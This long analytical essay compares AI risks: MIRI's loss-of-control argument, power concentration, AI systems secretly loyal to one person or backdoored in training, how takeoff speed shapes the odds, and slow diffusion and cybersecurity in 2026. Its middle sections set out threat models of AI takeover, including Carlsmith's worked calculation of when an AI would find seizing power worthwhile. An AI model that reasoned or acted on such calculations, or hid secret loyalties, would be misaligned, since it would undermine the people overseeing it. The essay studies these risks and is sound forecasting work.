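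In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book's central sentence, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", whether its intentions are good or bad. The sentence covers only superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding, so it does not imply that control is impossible in principle. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Soares was slightly less categorical and called everyone's death the most likely outcome.

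According to MIRI, people who build an ordinary technology can use it against their rivals, but people who build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) do not control it; instead, "the ASI has you". MIRI's researchers distinguish choosing the right goal for a system from getting any particular goal into it at all, and consider the second problem more fundamental. A tyrant has to solve it just as a philanthropist does, so MIRI denies that safety is a matter of the right people building superintelligence before the wrong people do.

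MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Extinction would rule out a lasting human dictatorship, so this estimate leaves less than a 10% chance for such a dictatorship and all the good outcomes combined.

Yudkowsky and Soares would still object to a human dictatorship. On the book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they reject a tightly controlled future and call it dystopian to lock civilisation into the values of the present century. They also think humanity should eventually build superintelligence, once we understand far more. Who would control it would then become an urgent question. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, granted on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who could keep control of a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage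 over everyone else.

Writers on power concentration begin with the opposite assumption. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, supposes that we are lucky and someone solves alignment, in which case AI would give immense power to those who controlled it. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing in a profile also called *Extreme power concentration*.

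The LessWrong post assumes that alignment will succeed but does not predict it, while MIRI predicts that alignment will fail with present methods. Both can therefore be right about what would follow from their assumptions. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raises concerns about both concentrated power and misalignment within a few sentences. He reasons that if one to five companies each run millions of copies of their few best systems, perhaps ten minds will decide almost everything. He says that "right now, nobody" decides what values those minds have, because no one has solved alignment.

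A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question matters for misuse because people can steer weaker systems well enough to get real work out of them, even if nobody could control a superintelligence. Before superintelligence existed, a group might use one of these weaker systems to make a pathogen, or an army might use thousands of them in a coup. A person who agrees with MIRI can therefore dismiss misuse of superintelligence, but needs another reason to dismiss misuse of weaker systems.

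*The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* describes how a laboratory that considers itself responsible and mainly fears misuse by others has a reason to race towards a powerful defensive AGI while releasing as little as possible to the public. People who think alignment is hard and fear accidents most see racing as one of the worst things a laboratory could do. The same laboratory could race or refrain from racing in good faith, depending on how easy it thinks alignment is.

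### When the two risks rise or fall together

Misuse can lead to AI takeover even after a coup has succeeded. Friederich describes a dictator who uses aligned AGI to hold on to power and gives it more and more freedom because the AGI handles threats better than the dictator can. At some point the dictator may no longer be able to take that freedom back, which would leave the AI in control.

Secret loyalties, discussed earlier as a route to a coup, are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. Suppose an engineer secretly trains a company's AI system to serve one executive. The system is aligned with the executive but misaligned with the company, its customers and the government, since it pretends to serve them while pursuing another goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a variant in which someone plants a backdoor during training, a hidden means of control that even the AGI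 may not be aware of. A forecaster has to decide in advance which category such an event belongs to.

Security against theft reduces both risks. Someone who steals a model's weights can use alignment techniques to turn it to new purposes, much as its designers could. Thieves have a strong incentive, since the most expensive models had already cost about $100 million to train by 2024. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even the US National Security Agency, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches. A stolen model may also end up with people who take less care over its alignment.

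The same is true of many kinds of oversight. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and rules that require computing companies to identify their customers. Less intense competition between companies and countries would also help, because a race encourages every kind of recklessness. These measures may not do much, but there is no obvious reason why a measure that lowers one risk should raise the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect such measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because society could do little once someone had released a system able and inclined to disempower humanity.

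Some policies do force a choice between risks. Publishing the weights of powerful models, for example, lets independent researchers study safety and keeps a few companies from having the technology to themselves, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. This makes power concentration less likely and misuse by terrorists more likely, and a single estimate for "misuse" that includes both may hide these opposite changes. Restricting powerful AI to very few people or organizations has the reverse effect. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the profile from 80,000 Hours, mentions an argument that concentrated power is acceptable because nothing else can stop an AI takeover, and criticizes it as overly clever.

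80,000 Hours points out that oversight can also fail more simply, because people in authority who want more power may be able to remove safeguards that get in their way. For example, verifying every customer's identity may do a good deal to stop a terrorist but nothing to stop the head of the company that runs the checks.

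## Does a fast takeoff make gradual and multi-agent risks less likely?

An obedient AI is most useful to a tyrant, and a disobedient one most dangerous to everybody, if no other system can match it. The length of takeoff affects how likely that is. The usual argument that a fast takeoff displaces slower dangers has five steps:

1. One project builds roughly human-level AI a little before its rivals.
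2. Its AI improves so quickly that a small lead in time becomes a huge lead in ability.
3. The project, or the AI itself, gains what Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough of a technological and general lead to dominate the world completely.
4. Whoever holds the advantage uses it to stop the rivals, and the world becomes unipolar.
5. Many comparable AI systems never get the years they would need to wear away human influence by competing, and they have little opportunity to fight one another.

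The second step depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If takeoff lasts two months, the leader finishes a month before the nearest rival begins. If it lasts five years, the rival is 95% of the way through its own takeoff when the leader finishes.

As a rough illustration, suppose that takeoff makes AI a thousand times as productive at research, and that productivity grows exponentially. A three-month lead then makes the leader about 1.4 times as productive as the follower at any moment in the five-year takeoff, and 5.6 times as productive in a one-year takeoff. In the two-month takeoff, the leader is a thousand times as productive for a while.

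A fast takeoff is neither necessary nor sufficient for one project to dominate. Two projects that start two weeks apart would stay fairly close even if takeoff lasted only two months, and a project three years ahead would have a large advantage throughout a five-year takeoff.

A decisive advantage only creates an opportunity to dominate. The fourth step, in which a person or an AI takes that opportunity, is easy to overlook. In the two-month case, the leader finishes three months before its rival. If it spends those months on medicine and mathematics and leaves the rival alone, the world will soon contain two far superhuman systems.

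### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment begins when institutions stop depending on people. That dependence is easiest to see in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that workers' share of output stayed near 60% for over a century. Shops stock coffee because customers can pay for it, and they can pay mainly because somebody needs their work. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company.

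If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Employers can respond to a strike by running more copies of a program, and people who have lost their incomes can achieve little with a boycott. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Employers must also pay social security contributions and obey labour laws for human staff, while few such obligations apply to AI. People have less reason to train for a job they expect a machine to be doing in ten years, so human skills can decline before the machines arrive.

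One institution might be able to protect people from another, as when a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies can bring them more profit. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures reinforce one another across the economy, politics and culture, so they doubt that people would simply notice the problem and fix it. People might stay rich while losing any say in where the economy goes. In a worse case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

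None of this requires a misaligned AI in the usual sense, because each system could do exactly what its operator wanted. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers would not be enough. Reliable AI might speed the process up, since people are more willing to hand over a business to a system they trust.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar outcome in the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe caused by many systems and institutions interacting, with none of them in charge. In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that manages staff better than human managers can, and the most automated companies outcompete the others. These companies come to trade mostly with each other and pursue goals that people no longer understand. By the time people realise that these goals are incompatible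 with their survival, the companies are too well defended and too important to shut down. They gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch separates this structural risk from the risk of a single rogue AI, which is useful for forecasting because evidence about takeoff speed affects the two estimates differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a rogue takeover is 40% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, while the structural risk is 5% in a fast takeoff and 35% in a slow one. Someone who thinks the two speeds are equally likely should put the rogue risk at 25% and the structural risk at 20%. If they become 90% sure of a fast takeoff, they should raise the rogue risk to 37% and lower the structural risk to 8%. The total is 45% both times, so a survey question about "AI catastrophe" alone would not detect the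 change.

### When a fast takeoff leaves the slower dangers in place

The structural risk in a fast takeoff is 5% in this example, but there are several reasons to think it could be much higher.

Several AI projects may take off at about the same time, because they buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read many of the same papers. Theft of a model's weights could also erase most of the leading project's advantage overnight. If several projects took off quickly, there would be little time for gradual disempowerment but plenty of opportunity for conflict, and human diplomats would struggle to keep up. The risk of conflict among AI systems therefore depends more on how far ahead the leading project is than on how fast takeoff happens.

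One dominant project may also give rise to many competing AI systems. "Unipolar" describes who is ahead, and a company that is far ahead could still sell its model to banks, armies and newspapers around the world. Each customer would use its copies against its rivals' copies. The supplier could stop this but might not want to, since competition among customers increases sales. Human workers would lose their bargaining power just as they would if ten companies supplied the models.

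A slow erosion can also come before a sudden seizure and make it easier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which analyses when an AI would have reason to seize power. Carlsmith thinks people too often stop at the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. An employee who would like ten million dollars may still choose not to rob her company, because she likes her job, dislikes lying, would have to live on the run, and might get caught.

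The same breakdown applies to an AI system's decision. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 10 to the system on some scale, minus 2 for things it would dislike doing along the way. A failed attempt is worth −20, and carrying on with its work is worth 1. Then an attempt is worth making only if the chance of success exceeds 75%. With the same goals, the system would keep working if its chance of success were 50% and would attempt a takeover if it were 95%.

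A decisive advantage makes the AI's decision much easier. Failure becomes so unlikely that fear of it hardly matters, and an AI with many ways to win can probably find one it doesn't mind using. Carlsmith considers it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI would have such an advantage, especially after a fast takeoff, but thinks people may well be able to prevent it. So takeoff speed affects the risk of AI takeover even if it doesn't affect how well people align the AI.

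But the chance of success would also rise from 50% to 95% without a fast takeoff if people spent twenty years handing power stations, police forces and banks to AI systems. Carlsmith describes a broader condition of "global vulnerability", in which people stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. If AI development continues unabated, Carlsmith expects this condition to be much harder to avoid than a single all-powerful system. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff can therefore give a high probability to gradual disempowerment and a fairly high one to AI takeover, because the first could make the second easier.

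Finally, people may hand power to AI even after a unipolar outcome. The discussion of misuse included the example of a dictator who relies more and more on AI. A well-meaning government with a monopoly on superhuman AI could do the same, one ministry at a time, because the AI's decisions kept turning out better. This government could keep people in charge without fearing that a rival would overtake it, which removes one of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would still depend less on its citizens' work and taxes.

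A fast takeoff therefore rules out gradual and multi-agent risks in fewer cases than the five-step argument suggests. If an AI system permanently takes control of the world a few months after reaching human level, the long process that Kulveit and Critch describe can't happen afterwards. If people control the leading system, or if it has close rivals, a fast takeoff rules out much less.

### What the evidence from 2026 says about speed

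On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed record of its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using the record as a first step towards a measure that competing laboratories could share. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well.

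The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. OpenAI used a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that an unreleased model had reached 0.732. These scores imply that the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

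Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

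Pachocki thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in training methods as early as 2027. 虎嗅网 reports that another jump in abilities might come at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.732 to the middle of that range in about three months at the new rate, compared with nearly two years at the old rate. A three-month lead could therefore matter much more in a takeoff that began under conditions like those of 2026 than it would have in 2024.

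The break in the trend may not be the start of a takeoff, for several reasons. One is that OpenAI's improvement may partly be a recovery. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. That would produce a sharp break without any help from AI, and the faster rate would last only until OpenAI had used up the backlog. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

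The measurements are also imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the set of test code was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of abilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss also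 seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in trend in two broad indexes of capability. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of output, so test scores can rise while loss barely changes. If so, the sudden fall in loss is weak evidence of whether overall ability has started to improve faster.

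A better sign of takeoff would be AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this directly, over 11 weeks, using internal data and about 15 interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI.

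If the estimate is right, AI must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that because computing power also contributes to progress, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the labour speed-up to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally put it at about twelve. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

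A takeoff of about a year would be between fast and slow, and a project three months ahead would have a large advantage, but others could still catch up. But the extrapolation assumes that each speed-up leads to another. If the speed of progress doubled only once, a five-year takeoff would still take two and a half years.

There is some evidence for a single doubling in the rate of progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps simply because Anthropic adopted the same method a year later. The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability at around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, which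 gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Performance at work may also lag behind performance on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasts gave tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as Google's. This counts against the most rapid forecasts, though the same internal figures can still improve quickly. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

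### How large are the leads?

Whether one developer gains a decisive advantage depends as much on its lead over competitors as on the pace of progress, and leads have usually been short. On Epoch AI's capability index, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days in spring 2025 before OpenAI's o3 passed it. OpenAI then led for seven months, until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, and regained the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has since taken the lead.

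A lead of a few weeks would not give anyone a decisive advantage in a one-year takeoff, but a lead of seven months would be more than enough in a two-month takeoff. Release dates are also a poor guide to what a company has internally, as with OpenAI's unreleased model. If a company used its best model for research and stopped selling it, its real lead could grow for months while the public ranking stayed the same.

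Faster research could widen or narrow these leads. If every company's research doubles in speed, a follower closes a given gap in ability in half the time. If each company's research speeds up in proportion to the quality of its own AI, the leader pulls away. The outcome then depends largely on how quickly methods spread between companies. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, so it evidently believes a rival could still gain a lot from reading about its methods.

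## Does slow diffusion of AI reduce harm or postpone it?

AI models can't replace a call-centre worker or help a doctor until somebody uses them, however fast the models improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this gap between improvement and use. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout. They describe this future as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

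Someone who accepts this view may want to lower several risk estimates at once. The case for doing so depends on whether slow adoption prevents a harm or only delays it past the forecast's deadline, and on what else slow adoption delays.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person or organisation decides to use a product. Diffusion, in their narrow sense, means changing procedures, organisational structures, laws and norms to suit the product, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. A hospital can sign a contract for a prediction program in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to decide which nurse answers the alarms and who is liable when the program misses a patient.

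Safety is one reason AI spreads slowly. According to the magazine Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor cite hospital tools that are meant to predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in real use. They also cite self-driving cars, which have taken longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

The records company Epic sold a tool meant to give early warning of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that is present in one in three patients who die in hospital. Epic claimed in its information sheet that the tool could tell a patient with sepsis from a patient without it at least 76% of the time. Outside researchers put the figure at 63%, where guessing would give 50%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis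 detection* (2024) reports that the tool did no better than guessing on data from before patients had received any tests or treatment. Some of its apparent skill may have come from doctors, who order tests for sepsis when they already suspect it.

A hospital that spent a year testing this tool before relying on it would have lost very little. But hospitals don't always wait, and Epic included the tool in record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States. By contrast, ICCN's *The deployment has already happened* cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of published AI algorithms for intensive care reach the bedside, mainly because of governance and infrastructure. "Slow diffusion" is an average of very different speeds, and the tools that spread fastest don't always work.

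### What slow adoption delays

Slow adoption delays job losses, because an employer has to install an AI system before it can replace anyone. It also delays the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues warn about, which requires firms and governments to stop depending on people. But it delays new treatments, cheaper services and defensive uses of AI too. Someone who expects employers to take twenty years to adopt AI should be able to explain why hospitals would take only five. A forecast that few jobs will be lost and many diseases cured by 2032 therefore needs a separate argument for each claim.

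Such an argument might start from the number of organisations that have to act. One laboratory can design a drug, while a large rise in unemployment requires decisions by thousands of employers. A benefit could then arrive before a harm even if every organisation were equally slow to adopt AI, although the drug would still need years of clinical trials. By the same reasoning, some harms could arrive early, since a cyberattack needs only one group willing to use AI for it.

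For job losses, delay can reduce the harm as well as postpone it. A firm with 1,000 clerks might have 50 retire or leave each year. If AI takes over their work evenly across twenty years, the firm never has to dismiss anyone. If the change takes four years, 200 clerks leave anyway and 800 lose their jobs. Delay helps less for a school-leaver who hoped to become a clerk, because the posts disappear in both cases. The same is true of a permanent loss of political influence, where a slower loss is only better if people use the time to change course.

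Time also helps because people are bad at predicting how a technology will affect society. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had thought imminent, had not happened by then. If a product spreads slowly, people can discover unexpected harms while it has few users.

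### When attackers adopt before defenders

Suppose a new AI capability makes it easy to find flaws in software. Attackers can use it to break into computers, and defenders can use it to repair the same flaws. If attackers take *a* months to adopt the capability and defenders take *d* months, where *d* is larger, computers are exposed for *d* − *a* months.

The table below uses invented numbers. Attackers need six months and defenders 24, and each month of exposure carries a 1% chance of a serious attack.

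| | Attackers adopt in month | Defenders adopt in month | Exposure in the first two years | Total exposure | Chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 24 | 18 months | 18 months | 17% |
| Both adopt six months later | 12 | 30 | 12 months | 18 months | 17% |
| Both delays double | 12 | 48 | 12 months | 36 months | 30% |
| Only the defenders' delay doubles | 6 | 48 | 18 months | 42 months | 34% |

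Adding six months to both the attackers' and the defenders' delays only postpones the danger. Doubling both delays also doubles the gap between them, so the total risk rises. Doubling only the defenders' delay makes the gap another six months longer, because the attackers keep their original six-month delay. An attacker who adopts a capability at once has no delay to double, so a slowdown that doubles everyone's delays is as bad as one that doubles only the defenders'.

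A forecast that ends too early can miss this. Over the first two years, doubling both delays cuts exposure from 18 months to 12, so the slower world looks safer. After month 30, its total exposure is higher. As with competing risks, a two-year forecast and a four-year forecast can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether slower diffusion is safer.

The table also assumes that defenders catch up permanently. If a new capability of this kind appeared every year and defenders needed two years to catch up on each, they would still be exposed to the first when attackers adopted the second, so from month six onward they would always be exposed to at least one.

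Attackers can get a new tool before defenders do even if they are no faster on average. Suppose there are 100 criminal groups and 100 hospitals. Each takes two years on average to adopt the tool, and its chance of doing so is the same every day until it does. On average, the first criminal group will have the tool after about a week, and the last hospital after about ten years. A single group can carry out an attack, and some patients remain at risk until the last hospital has the tool.

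### Cybersecurity in 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used to be fairly hopeful about the balance between AI's threats and its benefits for defence. Its early assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, predicted that AI would offset some of the threat it posed by improving detection and making software safer by design, though the NCSC did not know by how much.

By September 2026 Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, thought that defenders could not use AI as freely as attackers. His post, NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Martin (2026) summarises the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works,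 and a failed attempt does little harm to the attacker. A defender's program works on live systems, and it is often unclear whether it has succeeded. A person has to weigh each step and answer for it, because a faulty software patch can cut off a whole company's remote access, which some board members would see as little different from an attack.

So part of the defenders' delay is sensible caution, and removing it would cause some of the damage that defenders are trying to prevent.

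Attackers need time to learn too. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. But the AI may have hallucinated the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attackers had encrypted the victim's data in a way that no one could reverse. Mistakes like these can keep criminals from getting paid while still harming the victim.

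When Chismon wrote, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with automated hacking software. Security specialists had originally designed this software to test their own organisations' defences, but as it spread it also helped attackers.

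The centre also said that none of the weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs, were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, although future tools may be stealthier. These findings weaken the argument that slow adoption of AI leaves defenders helpless, because most victims could have protected themselves without AI.

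Still, organisations that could have protected themselves years ago may keep failing to do so. In November the centre blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the centre had already forecast a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind. A bank and a rural clinic may have very different values of *d*, so their average would be inaccurate for both.

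Faster attackers can also create exposure even if defenders change nothing. Suppose a company installs each patch 20 days after a flaw is announced. It was safe when attackers needed 30 days to exploit a flaw, but if AI cuts that to one day, the company is exposed for 19 days per flaw. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in 2026 that the time between disclosure and exploitation was still shrinking.

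KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours. Two AI models had just broken into the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The test had no active defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so real attacks should be harder. Even so, companies now face a harder choice, because patching within hours leaves little time to check that a patch won't break something.

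AI has also given defenders access to formal verification, which few of them had the resources for before. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every permitted input, rather than testing a selection of inputs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that the model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share.

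The guarantees cover 239 small test programs built from the 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that these programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory, given inputs under 64 MB and a mathematical model of one type of computer. They don't show that the libraries are secure in general. Work on shared libraries is unusually efficient because one repair can protect everybody who uses the code. But each organisation must still install the repaired version, and a proof about memory doesn't stop a thief who has found a forgotten access key.

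Developers can also give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their strongest models. In the table's starting case, a six-month head start would cut exposure from 18 months to 12. Anthropic tried something like this with Project Glasswing, a partnership that let selected organisations use its Mythos model for security work. But ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* reports that White House officials effectively banned Anthropic from offering the model to users outside the United States, and that Anthropic then withdrew it entirely. BT had just become the first British company to announce that it was taking part. By November Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that applied, according to its announcement of the model.

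The withdrawal further delayed defenders as well as attackers, and it may have delayed defenders more, since criminals can use open models that no government has restricted. Restricted release therefore reduces exposure only if the right organisations get access early and attackers can't soon find a substitute.

### Preparing during the delay

The case for slowing AI down is that people need time to prepare. A six-month pause in development would delay both adoption dates in the table by six months and leave the period of exposure unchanged, unless defenders used the pause to prepare. Replacing old equipment and deleting unused accounts would make them safer when the new capability arrived. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether they would do this. Software makers issued record numbers of patches after intelligence agencies warned in June about advanced AI, but the attacks that autumn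 still succeeded through weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If so, delaying approval of the cars leads to avoidable deaths.

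Kapoor and colleagues prioritise resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harms, including ones nobody predicted. They call it the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital with good offline backups can recover its records after a cyberattack, whichever AI model the attacker used. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think that aligning models and keeping them from dangerous people won't be enough.

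The argument rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their guide, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. If so, governments and organisations have many opportunities to prevent harm after a laboratory builds a powerful model. The claim also explains why Narayanan's slides on the same ideas, *AI as Normal Technology*, advise policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion together. Promoting diffusion could spread harms faster, but defenders can't benefit from AI they haven't adopted.

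The claim fits job losses and most cyberattacks well, but it fits AI takeover less well. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Second Thoughts contrasts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, developers build superintelligence in relative isolation in a research laboratory. A system that escaped control there could cause harm before hospitals and insurers adopted it, and people could not recover from a permanent takeover by restoring backups. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to lower a near-term estimate of gradual disempowerment, but a much weaker reason to lower one of AI takeover.

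### Could very capable AI remove the bottlenecks?

Most of the delays described so far come from the time people take to test a product, rewrite a procedure or train staff. Someone who expects superintelligence may reply that AI could do this work too. It could write the new software, design better trials and draft the regulations. Diffusion would then take less time than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor predict, because their prediction assumes that people do the work.

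Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, and should stay there, so a system couldn't overcome them even if it learned to improve its own design. For example, a regulator may refuse to approve a drug until researchers have followed patients for five years, however clever the drug's inventor is.

Kapoor and colleagues also use the example of clinical trials in 2026, but they warn against ending the discussion once someone has identified the bottleneck. They ask whether researchers could make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations, and whether regulators need reform. They concede part of the objection by treating the bottlenecks as movable. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly the bottlenecks will move and whether people or AI systems will decide when. Reforming a hospital or a drug regulator is very open-ended work,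 and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

Risk estimates depend on which bottlenecks AI removes first. If Flake's maxim is right, better AI mostly solves the kind of problem attackers have, and leaves defenders with committees, budgets and cautious boards. Many bottlenecks are also requirements for permission. A hospital needs a regulator's approval and its patients' trust, while a criminal group or an AI system that has escaped control needs neither. Removing only some bottlenecks could therefore speed up some harms more than the benefits, even if both eventually arrived.

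Slow diffusion is also weak evidence of how large AI's effects will eventually be. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the original essay, grants that organisations change slowly, especially where safety is critical, and that success on benchmarks may not carry over to real work. But it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to make AI's impact seem smaller than it will be. A technology that takes forty years to spread can still transform everything it reaches, so slow diffusion offers little reassurance in a forecast for 2100.

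### The missing quadrant

Kapoor and colleagues place the main positions on a two-by-two chart, based on whether someone takes AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously.

| | Bottlenecks not taken seriously | Bottlenecks taken seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformative potential taken seriously** | Superintelligence will sweep the bottlenecks away | AI will transform society, at a pace that people and institutions largely set |
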